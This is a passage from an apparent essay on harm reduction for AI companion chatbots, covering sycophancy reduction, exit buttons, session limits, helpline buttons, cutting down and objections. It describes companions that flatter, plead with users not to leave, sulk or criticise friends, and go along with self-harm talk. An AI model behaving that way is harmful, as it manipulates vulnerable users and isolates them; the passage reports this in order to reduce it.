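Attempts to reduce flattery have had mixed results. In *Beacon* (2025), errors in which a model put emotional validation ahead of sound reasoning fell from 7 of 15 to 2 of 11, but these numbers are too small to establish much. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reused ready-made adjustments for roles such as a sceptic, which could save hobbyists the work of making their own. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable adjustment to stop two small models from giving in when a user pushed back.

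A home user would also have to decide how far to turn a trait down. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate strength, so turning a very intense companion halfway down could make the average user more attached to it, even though it would flatter them less. Turning it down much further should reduce attachment, but the user may have wanted a companion in order to feel understood, and people with cold models felt about 10 points less understood, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people with warm ones.

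### Leaving a conversation and finding help

A chat program could have a button that closes the conversation without sending a goodbye to the model, so the model can't respond with a plea to stay. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left soonest after a neutral goodbye. Users who like to say goodbye could set the program to give a fixed, friendly reply.

A session limit lets a user decide in the afternoon when she will stop at night. If she can remove the limit with one click at midnight, it is only a reminder. The program could make any change to the limit take effect the next day, although she could still open a different program.

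Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika often went along with talk of self-harm, which is a good reason not to leave crisis help to the companion. A program can store emergency and helpline numbers for the user's country and keep them behind a button that is always visible. The button works without an internet connection and doesn't depend on a model to recognise a crisis, but somebody has to keep the numbers up to date. Like a naloxone kit, it is most useful if another person can act, so the user might add a friend's number. It can help in a suicidal crisis, but when a user drifts away from friends over months, there is no single moment when pressing it would reverse the harm.

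### Cutting down or switching

People who want to talk to a companion less may find it hard to say so in a forum for enthusiasts. *My Boyfriend is AI* examined a Reddit community in which 9.5 per cent of posts described emotional dependency or addiction, while 71 per cent mentioned no harm. A separate group for people cutting down could take their attachment seriously without encouraging it. One user wrote that losing a companion felt "like a good friend had died", and advice to delete the file is not enough for someone who feels that way.

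Stopping suddenly may also carry risks. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults experienced with role-play companions. They used companions on a research site running GPT-4.1, a closed model, for seven days and then went without for seven. People who initially had few emotional problems remained fairly stable. Three more vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the companions, but depressive symptoms worsened in some cases after they stopped. Nobody was randomly assigned to continue, so the study can't show whether stopping was the cause. The results are still a reason for vulnerable users to cut down gradually and with somebody to talk to.

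A gentler companion might make it easier to leave a manipulative one, much as methadone lets people stop using heroin without going into withdrawal. Knox and colleagues suggest that a well-designed companion could strengthen a user's self-control and help her rehearse difficult conversations before having them with people. The best substitute for a possessive character may be a kinder version of it, with the same name and shared memories. But if the user copies all the old messages across, the model will probably imitate their possessive style. A short summary of their conversations would keep the memories without giving the model hundreds of examples of that style.

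### A possessive partner at home

Suppose a man who lives alone downloads a character card for a possessive girlfriend because he wants to feel needed. A label on the card warns that the character objects when the user leaves and criticises his friends. He might choose a different card, but at the time he wants that behaviour. The chat program's default prompt encourages kindness, but the card's own prompt replaces it. The program also shows a warning, which he dismisses.

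Suppose a man has used a locally run companion for three weeks when he mentions dinner with his sister, and the character sulks. A filter might catch this, but he has probably turned it off by now because it also flagged scenes he enjoyed. If he had installed a version of the model that flatters less, he could reload the original in a few minutes. An exit button lets him go to dinner without reading another plea, provided he uses it instead of typing goodbye.

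After two months he has turned down several invitations. The program can show him how many hours he has spent talking, but not what he has missed. His sister might notice, or he might read a post by someone who has been through the same thing. He could then rewrite the character card so that the companion is glad when he goes out, and start a new conversation from a summary of the old one.

The user could switch off every safeguard on his own computer, but the published test result and the support group would still be there if he changed his mind.

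### Objections to these measures

These measures can help even if users can disable them, just as clean needles help even though people can ignore them, because many users accept whatever is easiest. 10a Labs found that 30 per cent of the software projects in its count used one family of altered models, Dolphin, mainly because a popular installation service offered it by default. The programmers who built those projects could easily have chosen something else. However, users who want the most intense experience are the most likely to change the settings, so the share of harm that safer defaults address will probably be smaller than the share of users they reach.

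Labels could also work as advertisements. A popular leaderboard on Hugging Face, run by DontPlanToEnd, already ranks models by how uncensored they are, and darkc0de's *UGI Index* uses its scores to recommend an uncensored model that fits in the user's available memory. A public ranking of manipulative companions could attract people in the same way. But leaving out the ranking would lose the part of the CoMPASS results on which both judges agreed, the order of the models. A host could compromise by naming the models that pass a test and leaving the rest unranked. Someone determined to find the most possessive character could still run the test himself or, more easily, search for the word "possessive".

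Developers might use harm reduction as cover by adding a helpline number to a manipulative product and calling it responsible. Companies already make similar claims. Rauh and colleagues quote Replika's promise of better mental well-being, yet they found dark patterns in every app they examined. A developer could also pick whichever AI judge gave its model the better score. Independent testing makes that harder, especially if the testers publish the conversations, as Singh and colleagues did. Safety features should not excuse a developer for deliberately training a model to be possessive.

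Children need more protection than advice and optional settings can give them. CoMPASS had no simulated users under 18, and Deng and colleagues recruited only adults, so neither study can show how well such measures would work for children. Limits on access can also fail. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that it is easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age, and that young people seem to be getting in despite its restrictions. A parent who controls the computer can stop a child from installing a chat program or lock its settings, though it would be hard to justify doing this to another adult. A teenager who gets round these controls would still benefit from an exit button and a helpline number.
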